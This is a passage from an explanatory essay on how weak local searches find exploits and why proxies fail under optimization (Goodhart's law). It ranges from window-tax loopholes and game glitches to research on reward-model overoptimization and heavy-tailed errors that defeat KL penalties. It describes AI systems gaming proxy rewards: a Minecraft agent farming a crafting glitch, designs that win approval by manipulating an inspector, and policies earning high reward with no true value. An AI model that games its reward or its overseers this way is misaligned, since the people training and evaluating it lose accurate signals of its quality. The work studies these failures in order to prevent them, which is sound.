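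Some players now use the crash to make *Tetris* run new code on unmodified cartridges. HITB's *Hackers discover how to reprogram NES Tetris from within the game* dates the basic idea to at least 2021, when players were studying a reconstruction of the game's program code. That was more than two years before any person reached the crash the idea depends on.

### The jump that nobody could repeat

In 2013 a speedrunner called DOTA_Teabag was playing the Tick Tock Clock level of *Super Mario 64* when Mario shot up to a much higher platform. Pannenkoek2012, a player known for analysing the game, offered $1,000 to anyone who could reproduce this "upwarp", which would have been valuable in speedruns. In terms quoted by Cheat Code Central, he asked for a file of recorded inputs and a saved state from an emulator, which would let anyone repeat the event exactly and inspect the code while it happened.

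Nobody collected the money, and Nintendo Life (2021) reports that the upwarp was never seen again. Pannenkoek eventually proposed a different explanation, that a particle from space may have struck the console and changed the contents of its memory. Pannenkoek had shown that changing one bit of Mario's stored height would produce the same jump. A changed bit is therefore a good explanation for the jump, but a particle is only one possible cause of that change, and the original event left no evidence that could confirm it.

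If the explanation is right, no sequence of button presses causes the upwarp, so the players who searched through those sequences would have failed even if they had tried every one.

Failure to reproduce an event doesn't prove this, though. A thousand failures in a row would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the trick works in fewer than about 3 attempts in 1,000. Nobody counted the attempts at the upwarp, and people presumably concentrated on inputs close to those in the recording, so their failure is weak evidence about inputs that differ more. The stronger evidence is that people examined the game's code and found nothing that could flip the digit.

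### Counting windows

People's responses to written rules are better recorded than their behaviour in games, particularly when a small change in behaviour causes a large change in tax. Economists call the threshold where this happens a notch. If people respond to a notch, more of them than expected end up just on the lower-tax side.

Britain taxed houses by their number of windows from 1696 to 1851. Parliament used windows as a proxy for wealth, partly because assessors could count them from the street. Schwab and Oates (2014), in *The Window Tax*, collected local tax records for 493 homes between 1747 and 1757, most of them in the market town of Ludlow. In those years the tax had three notches:

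- Houses with up to nine windows paid nothing.
- Houses with 10 to 14 paid sixpence for every window.
- Houses with 15 to 19 paid ninepence for every window.
- Houses with 20 or more paid a shilling, or twelve pence, for every window.

A tenth window therefore cost 60 pence a year, because the owner then owed tax on the other nine too. In 1761 Parliament extended the tax to houses with eight or nine windows, at a shilling per window. Schwab and Oates examined a second sample of 170 houses from the following years. For each notch, the table compares the number of houses just below it with the number that had one window fewer or one more.

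| Period | Windows just below the notch | Share of houses | Share with one fewer | Share with one more | Extra yearly tax for one more window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1747–57 | 9 | 18.9% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 60 pence |
| 1747–57 | 14 | 17.8% | 6.1% | 1.6% | 51 pence |
| 1747–57 | 19 | 6.5% | 3.4% | 1.0% | 69 pence |
| 1761–65 | 7 | 28.2% | 5.3% | 2.9% | 96 pence |

More than two in five houses in the first sample had exactly 9, 14 or 19 windows. Only 3 per cent had seven, which was not yet a notch. The second sample came from different counties, so local building styles might explain some of the change, but there is also national evidence that people responded to the tax. When Parliament extended it to houses with seven windows in 1766, the number of houses in England and Wales with exactly seven fell by nearly two-thirds.

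Some owners bricked up windows for good, which exploited the rule as written. Others boarded them up until the collector had gone, or put a few sacks of grain in a living room to pass it off as a store. These tricks made the recorded number of taxable windows wrong, a measurement error that the owners caused on purpose. The 1747 Act set a penalty of 20 shillings for each window reopened without notice. Schwab and Oates studied the years after the Act partly because the records had become more reliable.

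A strictly local search would often have failed to find the savings from bricking up windows. An owner with twelve windows, each worth ten pence a year in light and air, would save sixpence in tax by closing one and so end up fourpence worse off. Closing a second would lose another fourpence. Closing a third would bring the house down to nine windows and save 60 pence at once, for an overall gain of 42 pence. A search that closed one window at a time and reversed every change that made things worse would never reach that gain, but an owner who had read the tax schedule could see it from the start.

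Schwab and Oates also simulated 1,000 households, each of which chose the number of windows from 0 to 60 that left it best off. None chose 10, 11, 15 or 16, but 4.3 per cent of houses in the real sample had exactly ten windows. Schwab and Oates had fitted the simulation to the same records, so its general resemblance to them is expected. But the houses with ten windows suggest that a fair number of real owners did not have the best number for a household that cares only about light and money. Some may have liked the look of the tenth window, and others may never have calculated the best number.

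Owners didn't have to work out the answer alone, either. Schwab and Oates cite a London carpenter who testified in 1848 that almost all the households on one Soho street had hired him to close up windows, so a household there could copy its neighbours or ask him.

### Fuel-economy ratings

Firms also respond to notches. The US Gas Guzzler Tax applies to new cars with poor fuel economy. It starts at $1,000 for a car rated at 22.4 miles per gallon, just below the 22.5 needed to avoid the tax, and rises in further jumps as fuel economy falls. Window stickers also create thresholds, because they show ratings rounded to whole numbers.

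Sallee and Slemrod (2012) found in *Car notches* that carmakers respond to both kinds of threshold by adjusting their ratings precisely, so that cars only just qualify for the better treatment. Such an adjustment does little for the purpose of the tax, since a car that gets 22.5 miles per gallon instead of 22.4 saves only about two and a half gallons of fuel over 12,000 miles.

Engineers can gain a tenth of a mile per gallon from small changes to a car, such as to its tyres, gearing or weight. Each change leaves the rest of the car as it was, and the engineers can test or predict its effect. This is a local search around an existing design, but the engineers are strong optimizers. They use their knowledge of the threshold, the test procedure and the car's mechanics to decide when to start a small search and when to stop.

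An unusual number of cases just on the favourable side of a threshold does not show whether people changed their behaviour or the measurement. Schwab and Oates mention a case in which only the measurement could have changed. Records of the heights of French conscripts show too few men just above 1.57 metres, the minimum height for service in the imperial army, and too many just below it. The men could not make themselves shorter, so either they stooped or someone wrote down the wrong number.

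### Loopholes in everyday requests

Psychologists have studied loopholes as a way of responding to requests that people would rather not carry out. *Loopholes*, a paper in the journal *Cognition*, opens with a confrontation during the Russian revolution of 1917. Officers ordered Cossack cavalry to block a march of mill-workers. The Cossacks lined up their horses across the road and stayed still while the workers ducked under the horses and marched on.

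Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, asked 260 American parents about 425 children aged 3 to 18. According to the parents, 60 per cent of the children used loopholes or had done so in the past. One child, told to stop jumping on a couch, jumped on the other couch. Another, told to do some reading, read one sentence. The habit typically began at five or six, was most frequent at seven or eight and tapered off at nine or ten.

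The figures depend on parents' memories, and parents may well remember a clever answer better than a plain refusal. Bridgers and colleagues had also given the parents a definition of a loophole, with examples, though more than nine in ten could then tell a loophole from disobedience in test stories.

In a second study, 55 adults read stories in which a child obeyed a parent, refused or found a loophole, and rated how much trouble would follow on a scale from 0 to 3. They expected loopholes to cause about 0.65 points less trouble than refusals, and parents to be less upset and more amused. In a pilot with 20 children, the difference was 0.61 points among those under about six and 1.16 among the older ones, but with only ten children in each group, the gap between the ages could easily be chance. *Learning Loopholes*, which reports four studies with 733 participants, confirmed that children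 expect less trouble for a loophole than for disobedience.

Children can also invent loopholes on request. In an experiment described in BOLD, fifty children aged five to nine helped a child in a story to be "a little tricky or sneaky" about a parent's request. The older children came up with more loopholes. In the *Cognition* paper, adults predicted loopholes most often where two people's goals conflict and openly refusing would have bad consequences. People reported using them mostly with equals or with anyone who had authority over them.

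*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) lists four abilities that exploiting a loophole requires: representing one's own goal, inferring the other person's goal, noticing that the two conflict, and noticing that the instruction is ambiguous. GenProg has none of these abilities, yet it returned an empty list when its designers wanted a sorted one. A child who is told to "put the tablet down", and who puts it on the table and keeps watching, produces a very similar result by a different process. The child considers perhaps two or three meanings of the instruction, picks a convenient one and acts on it once, whereas GenProg needs many blind trials.

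The list therefore describes only one way to find a loophole. The *Cognition* paper takes a similar view of machines, arguing that they do not willfully misunderstand people any more than a collapsing bridge is lazy.

### Many people taking small steps

The human cases cannot show that a weak optimizer would have found the same exploits, because the people in them read program code, understood what a parent meant, and planned ahead to close three windows. Their searches were also often enormous. Millions of people had played *Super Mario 64* by the time the upwarp became famous, and nobody knows how many hours of play it took to find any of its glitches.

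But hardly any of these people searched globally. The carmakers adjusted existing cars, and most speedrunners start with the fastest known route and change part of it. Their work also builds on earlier work. Another MetaFilter post, *After 34 Years, Someone Finally Beat Tetris* (2024), credits Gibson's record partly to the many players and researchers who came before him. Lenat and Eurisko built their winning fleets through thousands of successive adjustments.

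A speedrunning community resembles an evolutionary algorithm with a very large population, because players copy the best runs, vary them and combine them. An evolutionary algorithm that scored attempts by finishing time would discard a run that crashed the game, but a speedrunner may see the crash as a sign that the processor has jumped to the wrong part of memory, and publish the recording for others to examine. Communities can therefore preserve a first step that saves no time by itself long enough for someone else to find the second.

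## Why a local search can reach an extreme exploit

Many of the searches in these cases tried fewer than a million candidates, yet some of their exploits look far too unlikely to have been found by chance. To see how this can happen, suppose each bit in a 100-bit string has one correct value, and the string scores one point for each correct bit. Only one string scores 100. Random sampling would need about 2¹⁰⁰ draws, or roughly 10³⁰, to find it. At a billion draws a second, that would take 40 trillion years.

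A hill climber starts from a random string, which has about 50 correct bits. It flips one randomly chosen bit at a time and keeps the flip if the score rises. When k bits are still wrong, a flip corrects one of them with probability k/100, so the next improvement takes 100/k trials on average. The whole climb takes about

100 · (1/50 + 1/49 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 450 trials

The first improvement takes about two trials and the last takes 100. If random sampling used the same 450 trials, its best string would have only about 65 correct bits.

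The hill climber is a weak optimizer, but it succeeds because the score responds to each bit separately. If every string except the complete one scored zero, almost no flip would change the score, and a climber that keeps only improvements would never leave its starting point. If it also kept flips that made no difference, it would wander at random and need about 2¹⁰⁰ trials, as random sampling does.

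Most real problems lie between these extremes. Suppose the string consists of blocks of equal length, and a block scores only when all its bits are correct. At each step, the search now replaces one randomly chosen block with a different random pattern and keeps the change if the score rises.

| Bits per block | Average number of trials |
|---|---|
| 1 | 450 |
| 5 | 2,200 |
| 10 | 30,000 |
| 25 | 280 million |
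| 100 | 10³⁰ |

The best string is equally rare under random sampling in every row, so its rarity is a poor predictor of how hard it is for a local search to find. The difficulty depends on the largest change the search must make without any reward on the way. A budget of 800,000 trials, about what the *Q\*bert* agent used for a thousand updates, is ample for blocks of 10 bits and far too small for blocks of 25.

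### What puts an exploit within reach

Several conditions help a local search reach an extreme exploit: exploits are common, partial exploits already raise the score, many starting points lead to the exploit, each trial takes little compute, and the error behind the exploit has no upper bound.

Exploits can be common as a group even if each one is rare. Suppose a simulator has 1,000 separate flaws, and a random candidate triggers any given flaw once in 100,000 trials. Finding one particular flaw would take about 100,000 trials, but finding any flaw would take only about 100. Researchers see only the flaw that the search happened to hit, so its discovery looks like extraordinary luck. This may be partly why Taylor and Massey ran into trouble with every physics engine they tried. Whether a local search finds an exploit also depends on how common exploits are near its starting point. GenProg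 starts from a program that mostly works, so a harmful deletion is always one edit away.

Partial credit helps a local search in the same way as the single points in the bit string. In 1996 Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving networks to steer a simulated robot arm to a target in midair, and Lehman and colleagues report that the search suddenly took five times as long as before. A change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor, so the arm could not turn directly towards distant targets. Instead, it slowly turned its elbow away from the target and then whipped it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot, and it repeated this until it arrived. If the score rose as the arm got closer, one swing would already have raised it, and each further swing would have raised it a little more. The twitching swimmers had an even smoother path, since under the Euler method any increase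 in speed brings more free energy.

The size of the basin determines which of several solutions a local search finds. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici built small robots with two motorized wheels and two light sensors, and evolved the strengths of the connections between sensors and motors. They wanted to know whether evolution would find a well-known design for driving towards a light, described by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, in which each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side so that the robot turns towards the brighter side.

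The evolved robots reached the light, but often in strange ways. Some reversed into it while facing the dark, and others spun in eccentric loops that carried them towards it. Watson and Ficici found that an extremely large part of the search space produces spinning, and that a small change can tighten or loosen the loops. Braitenberg's design needs a delicate balance between slight turns in both directions, so it occupies a tiny part of the space. Spinning was also a good solution rather than an exploit, because it kept working at high motor speeds, tolerated differences between individual robots better, and got stuck in corners less often.

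Whether a local search reaches an exploit depends more on the width of the exploit's basin (the set of starting points that lead to it) than on how high the exploit scores. Suppose that 95 per cent of starting points lead to one solution and 5 per cent to another that scores higher. A hill climber that starts once will end at the lower-scoring solution 95 per cent of the time, while an exhaustive search will always choose the higher-scoring one, however small the difference. Lehman and colleagues remark that exploiting a loophole is often functionally simpler than doing the task. If simple behaviours also have more working variants, which seems likely, their basins will tend to be wide.

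Fast trials let a search find exploits that any single trial is unlikely to find. If one trial in a million succeeds and a simulated trial takes a millisecond, the first success takes about 17 minutes on average. If each trial takes an hour on a real robot, the first success takes about 114 years on average. Failures in a simulator also do no damage, whereas a real robot that twitched as hard as Sims's swimmers might break before it reached a useful speed.

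### Errors without an upper bound

An error's size limits how much harm it can do, whatever the search method. Write the proxy score as

U = V + X

where V is the candidate's true value and X is the error. Suppose that the error never exceeds B in either direction. The candidate with the highest proxy score then has a true value within 2B of the best available, because the error can have raised the winner by at most B and lowered the best candidate by at most B. If an examiner's marks are never off by more than 5 points, the student with the top mark is at most 10 points worse than the best student. This guarantee holds even for an exhaustive search over an infinite number of candidates.

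Without a bound, there is no such guarantee. The simulated spring can gain energy until its numbers overflow, and Mario's backward speed, unlike his forward speed, has no cap. Random errors can be unbounded too, and selection favours large ones even if the errors average zero. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average.

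Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It weakens as the true values of the options move further apart, which Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* after finding a fault in their original simulation. The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, with larger adjustments for less certain estimates.

More options make the curse worse, at a rate that depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The largest of n independent normal errors grows very slowly, like √(2 ln n). If the probability of an error above x falls only like 1/x^α, the largest error grows like n^(1/α). Such power-law errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026)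 covers a family that includes milder heavy tails, where the probability falls like exp(−x^θ) and the largest error grows like (ln n)^(1/θ). The table uses θ = ½. Because the columns' units are not comparable, only the growth down each column can be compared.

| Number of trials | Normal: √(2 ln n) | θ = ½: (ln n)² | α = 3: n^(1/3) | α = 2: n^(1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 48 | 10 | 32 |
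| 1 million | 5.3 | 190 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 6.4 | 430 | 1,000 | 32,000 |

To double the largest normal error, a sampler that has made 1,000 draws needs a trillion. With α = 2, it needs 4,000.

These rates apply to independent draws. A local search with a slope to follow can do much better, so light tails limit it much less. In the bit-string example, the number of correct bits in a random string has a standard deviation of 5, which puts the perfect string ten standard deviations above the average, yet the hill climber reached it in 450 trials.

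The tail also determines how much true value comes with a high proxy score. If V and X are independent and normal with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy is, on average, a gain in true value. The best of a million draws is then about three and a half standard deviations above average in true value, and its score is about twice as far above average. If V is still normal but X has a power-law tail with α = 2, the largest error is around 1,000, far larger than any difference in V, so the candidate with the largest error wins and its true value is about average.

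*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results for a selector that accepts only candidates whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, raising the threshold raises the average true value of the accepted candidates without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed enough compared with the true value, that average eventually returns to the average for unselected candidates as the threshold rises.

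They also examined a standard safeguard in training language models. Developers often train a model to score highly on a reward model, fitted to people's choices as in the backflip experiment, and penalize it for drifting from its original behaviour. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a new distribution P has moved from the original Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x))

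A penalty on KL divergence from the original model can be almost useless when errors are heavy-tailed. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x², the original model produces an error above 10,000 once in 100 million outputs. A new policy could produce such errors once in 1,000 outputs without otherwise changing the relative frequencies of outputs. Its average proxy score would rise by more than 10, but its KL divergence would be only about 0.01. With normal errors, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 50,000. Kwa and colleagues proved that under heavy-tailed error, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward at a divergence close to zero while providing no more true value than the original model, which they call catastrophic Goodhart.

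The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training unfolds. A policy that learns from its own samples can't reinforce an output it has never produced, and it will rarely get the chance to reinforce one that appears once in 100 million samples. Selecting the best of n samples is safer in this respect, because it can make any output at most n times as common as before. Zhang and colleagues derive a related limit on how fast the reward can grow under this kind of selection. They also propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which penalizes making rare outputs common much more heavily. In their experiments, this kept the proxy closer to the true reward.

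Kwa and colleagues then used two openly available reward models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The rewards looked light-tailed, except for one ambiguous case with random tokens. They also ran a local search, using gradients to choose which tokens to change, and found text with a higher reward. But the original model was so unlikely to write that text that using it 1 per cent of the time would have caused 13.35 units of divergence from that model and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find worse text, since there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

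Selecting candidates by a proxy score can fail even when the error is light-tailed, if the error depends on the true value. In one of their examples, the true value V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact except when V is between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. A candidate with a proxy score of 10 almost certainly has a V in that middle range and a large error, because a candidate truly worth 10 is far rarer. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted candidates falls back to zero, although the error is light-tailed and averages zero for every value of V.

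Capping the proxy prevents the error from growing without limit, but the cap can create a new fault. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a program that trades shares. Real profits are heavy-tailed, so a program whose rewards stop at a fixed limit can receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Climbing and sampling to the same score

A local search usually reaches a higher proxy score than sampling does on the same budget, which is reason enough to expect it to do more damage. It's less obvious whether climbing to a given score does more damage than reaching the same score by luck, a question the AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant raised in 2019.

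*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) classifies the ways in which optimizing a proxy makes it a worse measure of the goal. Two of its categories are relevant here. Regressional Goodhart, the general form of the optimizer's curse, occurs because selecting for a proxy also selects for its error. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection moves into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when Punch's algorithm put all the carbon atoms at one point.

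Garrabrant was used to thinking of optimization as sampling, with "n bits of optimization" meaning a choice among 2ⁿ random points, but he doubted that this described other methods well. The bit string example supports his doubt, since the hill climber achieves 100 bits of optimization in 450 trials, while 450 random draws achieve about nine. He also worried about a practical case in which an AI system designs rockets and a person approves or rejects them. He suspected that approval would remain a good guide to quality even if the person looked at a large number of sampled designs, but not if a local search had optimized the designs for approval.

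One proposed experiment compares points with similar proxy scores. The experimenter picks a true function V and a proxy U, collects some points by random sampling and others by sampling followed by local search on U, and keeps only those in a narrow band of high U scores. If the points from local search have lower V values than the randomly sampled ones, local search makes U a less reliable guide to V than random sampling does.

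Evan Hubinger and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen ran the experiment with small neural networks:

1. They built the true function as a network with three hidden layers of ten neurons each, and trained it on 1,023 random data points for 5,000 steps. Untrained networks had turned out so smooth that a proxy could copy them too easily.
2. They trained a proxy network of the same design for 1,000 steps to match the true function at 50 random points.
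3. They sampled a million points uniformly from a ten-dimensional space.
4. They moved each of those points by 50 gradient steps to raise its proxy score.
5. They grouped the sampled and climbed points into bands reaching 0.01 to either side of a proxy score, and compared their true values within each band.
6. They repeated everything ten times and averaged the results.

The climbed points had consistently lower true values than sampled points with the same proxy score. Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen then trained the proxy to match the true function's gradient (the direction and steepness of its slope) at the sample points, instead of its height. With this change, the climbed points had higher true values than the sampled ones.

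They checked the method in two ways. First, they compared the average proxy scores of the two groups within each band. These differed by no more than 0.01, so the bands were narrow enough. Second, they replaced the gradient steps with picking the best of 100 random points. This should make no difference once the proxy score is fixed, and it made none.

A calculation suggests why the slopes mattered. Suppose that at some point the true value V has a slope of 1 in one direction and the error X has a slope of 3 in a perpendicular direction. A gradient step moves along each direction in proportion to its slope, so V and X rise in the ratio 1² to 3², and only a tenth of the rise in the proxy is real. Under sampling, the split depends on how much V and X vary over the whole space. If they vary equally and are both normal, half of the rise is real. A proxy's values can be fairly accurate even if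 its errors are steep between data points. Fitting the gradients removes much of that steepness, and climbing then works better than sampling.

The experiment used tiny networks and arbitrary functions, and the second proxy got ten times as much data from each point, because a gradient in ten dimensions consists of ten numbers and a height is only one. Still, local search clearly has no fixed disadvantage, because the same climbing procedure did worse with one proxy and better with the other.

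One reply to Garrabrant argued that local search could be the safer method for rockets. Rain that falls at random on the United States is much more likely to flow to the mouth of the Mississippi than into Death Valley, which is lower. Working rockets probably have broad basins like the Mississippi's, because many almost-working designs surround them. A design that wins approval by spelling out a message to the inspector is much more fragile, since most small changes would garble the message. Local search would then mostly find real rockets, while sampling would find each kind of design in proportion to its share of the design space.

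The argument that broad basins favour honest designs is plausible for exploits that depend on many exact details. But the evolved robots show that the design an engineer intends may be the fragile one, and deleting a feature from a program is more robust than repairing it. The argument therefore has to be checked separately for each problem.

### Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning

A larger experiment with language models allowed a comparison like the one Garrabrant had proposed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed a true score that was easy to measure, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, mostly on these labels.

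Gao and colleagues optimized the answers against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n selection draws n answers from an unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning, here with the PPO algorithm from the hide-and-seek experiment, changes the model step by step. Best-of-n is the sampling method in this comparison, but its samples are far from uniform because they all come from a model that already writes sensible answers. Gao and colleagues therefore describe it as a search very close to the original policy.

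With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues described the gold score with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

They calculated the divergence for best-of-n as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) treats as an upper bound. They chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Under this formula, the gold score falls back to its starting level at four times the divergence at which it peaked. For example, if the best of 20 answers gives the highest gold score, the best of about 10,000 is no better than an unselected answer. Under the other formula, the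 gold score falls back to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak divergence.

Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same damage. Gao and colleagues concluded that divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization between methods, since a model can change in many ways that affect neither score. The methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but later reached a higher peak gold score. The answer to Garrabrant's question in this setting therefore depended on the score at which one compared the methods.

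The experiment is limited by its use of a gold model in place of people, which leaves out any errors people make in judging answers. Gao and colleagues also used mostly default PPO settings and ran nearly all their tests in one environment. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the formulas might fail for models that could.

They blamed the fall in the gold score mainly on extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers are better may learn to reward length, and then give high scores to answers that are much too long. Kwa and colleagues later reasoned that light-tailed errors independent of the true value could not have caused the decline. They therefore suspect that the errors depend on the true value, which is compatible with the earlier explanation.

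A proxy can also fail after a good start because of the geometry of the set of possible policies. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied small simulated worlds in which they could calculate the effect of every policy. Suppose a policy has two adjustable quantities, x and y, which start at zero and can rise to 1 and 3 respectively. The proxy is x + y and the true reward is 2x − y. Steepest ascent on the proxy first raises both quantities equally. When they reach 1, the proxy is 2 and the true reward has risen from 0 to 1. Because x is now at its limit, the search can only raise y. As y rises to 3, the proxy increases to 4 and the true reward falls to −1.

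An exhaustive search would go straight to that bad end point, whereas a local search passes through better points on the way. Karwowski and colleagues therefore propose stopping the search early, at a point calculated from how wrong the proxy could be. In their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases. Their algorithm had a complete description of each world, so the figure is not an estimate of how often a weak optimizer would have this problem.

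Later experiments with language models broadly supported the rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model to exploit. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the peak depends on the amount of preference data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

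The highest true reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The largest of n normal errors grows with n at the same slow rate, and Aouad and colleagues show that the cause is the same, because the task resembles picking the best of many normally distributed options from noisy comparisons. Collecting 500 times as much data, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, increases that square root by only about 40 per cent. The pattern held for best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers and for an idealized version of reinforcement learning that reweights the same pool of answers. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy step by step, so their result does not show whether climbing is worse than sampling.

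The number of samples at which the damage begins can be very small. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers questions with right and wrong answers, where the proxy scores of each kind follow a normal distribution. Right answers score higher on average, by a gap g, but the scores of wrong answers have a larger standard deviation, by s. Best-of-n selection then becomes more accurate at first and less accurate later, because the very highest scores increasingly belong to wrong answers. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one at about

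n* = exp(g² / 2s²)

If g is 1, this happens at about 3,000 samples when s is 0.25 and at about seven when s is 0.5. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes setting the limit on samples by auditing some of the candidates and measuring how their true quality changes with their rank on the proxy.

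## Exploits that weak searches miss, and the limits of the evidence

A search that finds one exploit quickly may keep finding the same one, however often it runs. Electronic Arts, which makes the ice hockey game *NHL 26*, had this problem while testing the program that controls the goalies. Human testers look for shots that the goalie can rarely stop, and they must start again whenever the developers change the goalie. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, tried to automate part of this work with reinforcement learning.

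### Twenty runs and two ways to score

The researchers trained an agent to play a lone forward against the goalie. It used the same buttons and sticks as a human player. It could act only on every fifth frame, and they smoothed its stick movements so that it could not rely on superhuman reactions. It earned rewards for goals, and smaller ones for bringing the puck closer to the net and for taking promising shots. A run ended when the agent's scoring rate reached 90 per cent or had not improved for 50,000 training steps.

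Fuchs and colleagues ran this search twenty times on one PC, with different random numbers each time. Each run took between 16 and 152 minutes. Nine ended in a snapshot from the left of the goal and the other eleven in a backhand from the right. Twenty runs can't rule out a third strategy with up to about a 14 per cent chance of appearing in each run, so more runs might have found one, but repeating the search would be a slow way to look.

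The team then added a memory to the same method:

1. Train an agent from scratch until it stops improving.
2. Let its best version score 100 goals, and record the average position of the shot and the most common type of shot.
3. Add this strategy to a list, unless the agent scores on fewer than 10 per cent of its attempts.
4. Train a new agent from scratch, but give it no reward for a listed type of shot from within two metres of the listed position.
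5. Repeat.

Step 4 flattens each peak in the landscape that an earlier agent climbed, so the next agent has to climb a different one. In two experiments of ten rounds each, the agents found the two familiar strategies and eight more. When the team first showed its results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had found in hours of play. These exploits were still in the game because the team had used an outdated version.

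Extra computing does not explain the difference. Ten rounds took 14 hours, while the twenty ordinary runs must have taken between 5 and 51 hours in total. Each agent was also the same kind of learner as before, with no planning and no model of the goalie. A weak local search was therefore enough to find one way past the goalie, but finding many required something to steer it away from the solutions it had already found.

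Fuchs and colleagues do not say how many exploits the testers had found in total, so it is unclear whether the improved method found most of them. It missed some strategies, since each experiment found at least one that the other did not. The researchers therefore warn that an exploit's absence from a new run does not prove that a repair has worked. They also extended one experiment to 30 rounds over 48 hours. Of the first 19 rounds, 16 produced a strategy that scored often enough to list, but only 3 of the last 11 did. The method was running out of strategies it could reach, but other exploits may have remained.

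The results also depended on how the researchers described a strategy. Some agents scored without shooting, and the program at first failed to list those goals because it recorded only shots. Another agent shot from two places, depending on where it started. About a third of its shots fell outside the two-metre circle around their average position, so later agents could still earn reward by copying them. A person also had to review the whole list because the method cannot separate exploits from fair ways to score.

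### Stuck on its back

Local searches also get stuck on solutions that aren't good exploits. The half-cheetah is a two-dimensional simulated animal with two legs and six joints, and its reward depends mainly on how fast it moves forward. In one well-known training run, it learned to slide along on its back.

In this run, the cheetah may have first learned that falling forward earns more reward than standing still. A harder push may then have turned the fall into a flip, which carried it slightly further. Once it reliably landed on its back, wriggling forward would have increased its reward immediately, while learning to get up and run would have lowered its reward for a long time before raising it. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016) describes similar traps in simulated walking and running tasks, where an agent may stay at the start or dive forward slowly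 because the reward penalizes effort and falling over.

Experimenters still build in precautions. *Multi-action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* (2026) requires a simulated half-cheetah to get past walls, tunnels and stairs, and ends the trial if its torso tips too far. It also drops the usual penalty for effort, because that penalty can trap the search if the agent does not learn a task quickly.

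The same kind of trap can keep a search from reaching an exploit, as happened in the two *Q\*bert* runs that never found the blinking platforms.

An exploit can also stop an agent from progressing, as in a *Minecraft* project at OpenAI that Dharna and colleagues describe. The team first trained a network to imitate online videos of people playing, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make increasingly advanced tools. Because of a glitch in *Minecraft*, a player who clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory quickly enough will see the item appear without having made it. The item is useless, but the reward function counted it. The agent learned to collect this reward and never made a real crafting table, so it could not make even a wooden pickaxe.

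The search did not find the glitch when the team started from a network trained to imitate only the first few minutes of human games, when players nearly always make basic tools. The team suspects that this network already had a strong habit of making tools properly. If so, whether the search found the exploit depended on where it started, since the glitch was available to both networks.

### Montezuma's Revenge and Go-Explore

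In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an explorer collects keys and treasure in a maze of underground rooms. A player often has to make hundreds of precise moves between rewards, so an agent that learns only from the score gets almost no guidance. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that standard reinforcement learning methods had scored 2,500 points or less, even with up to 22 billion frames of play.

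Planning did not help either. A tree search that tried sequences of moves inside the game emulator scored zero because there were too many possible situations to explore. In the similar game *Pitfall*, many moves lose the player a few points and rewards are very rare, so agents learned to stand still or pace back and forth near the start.

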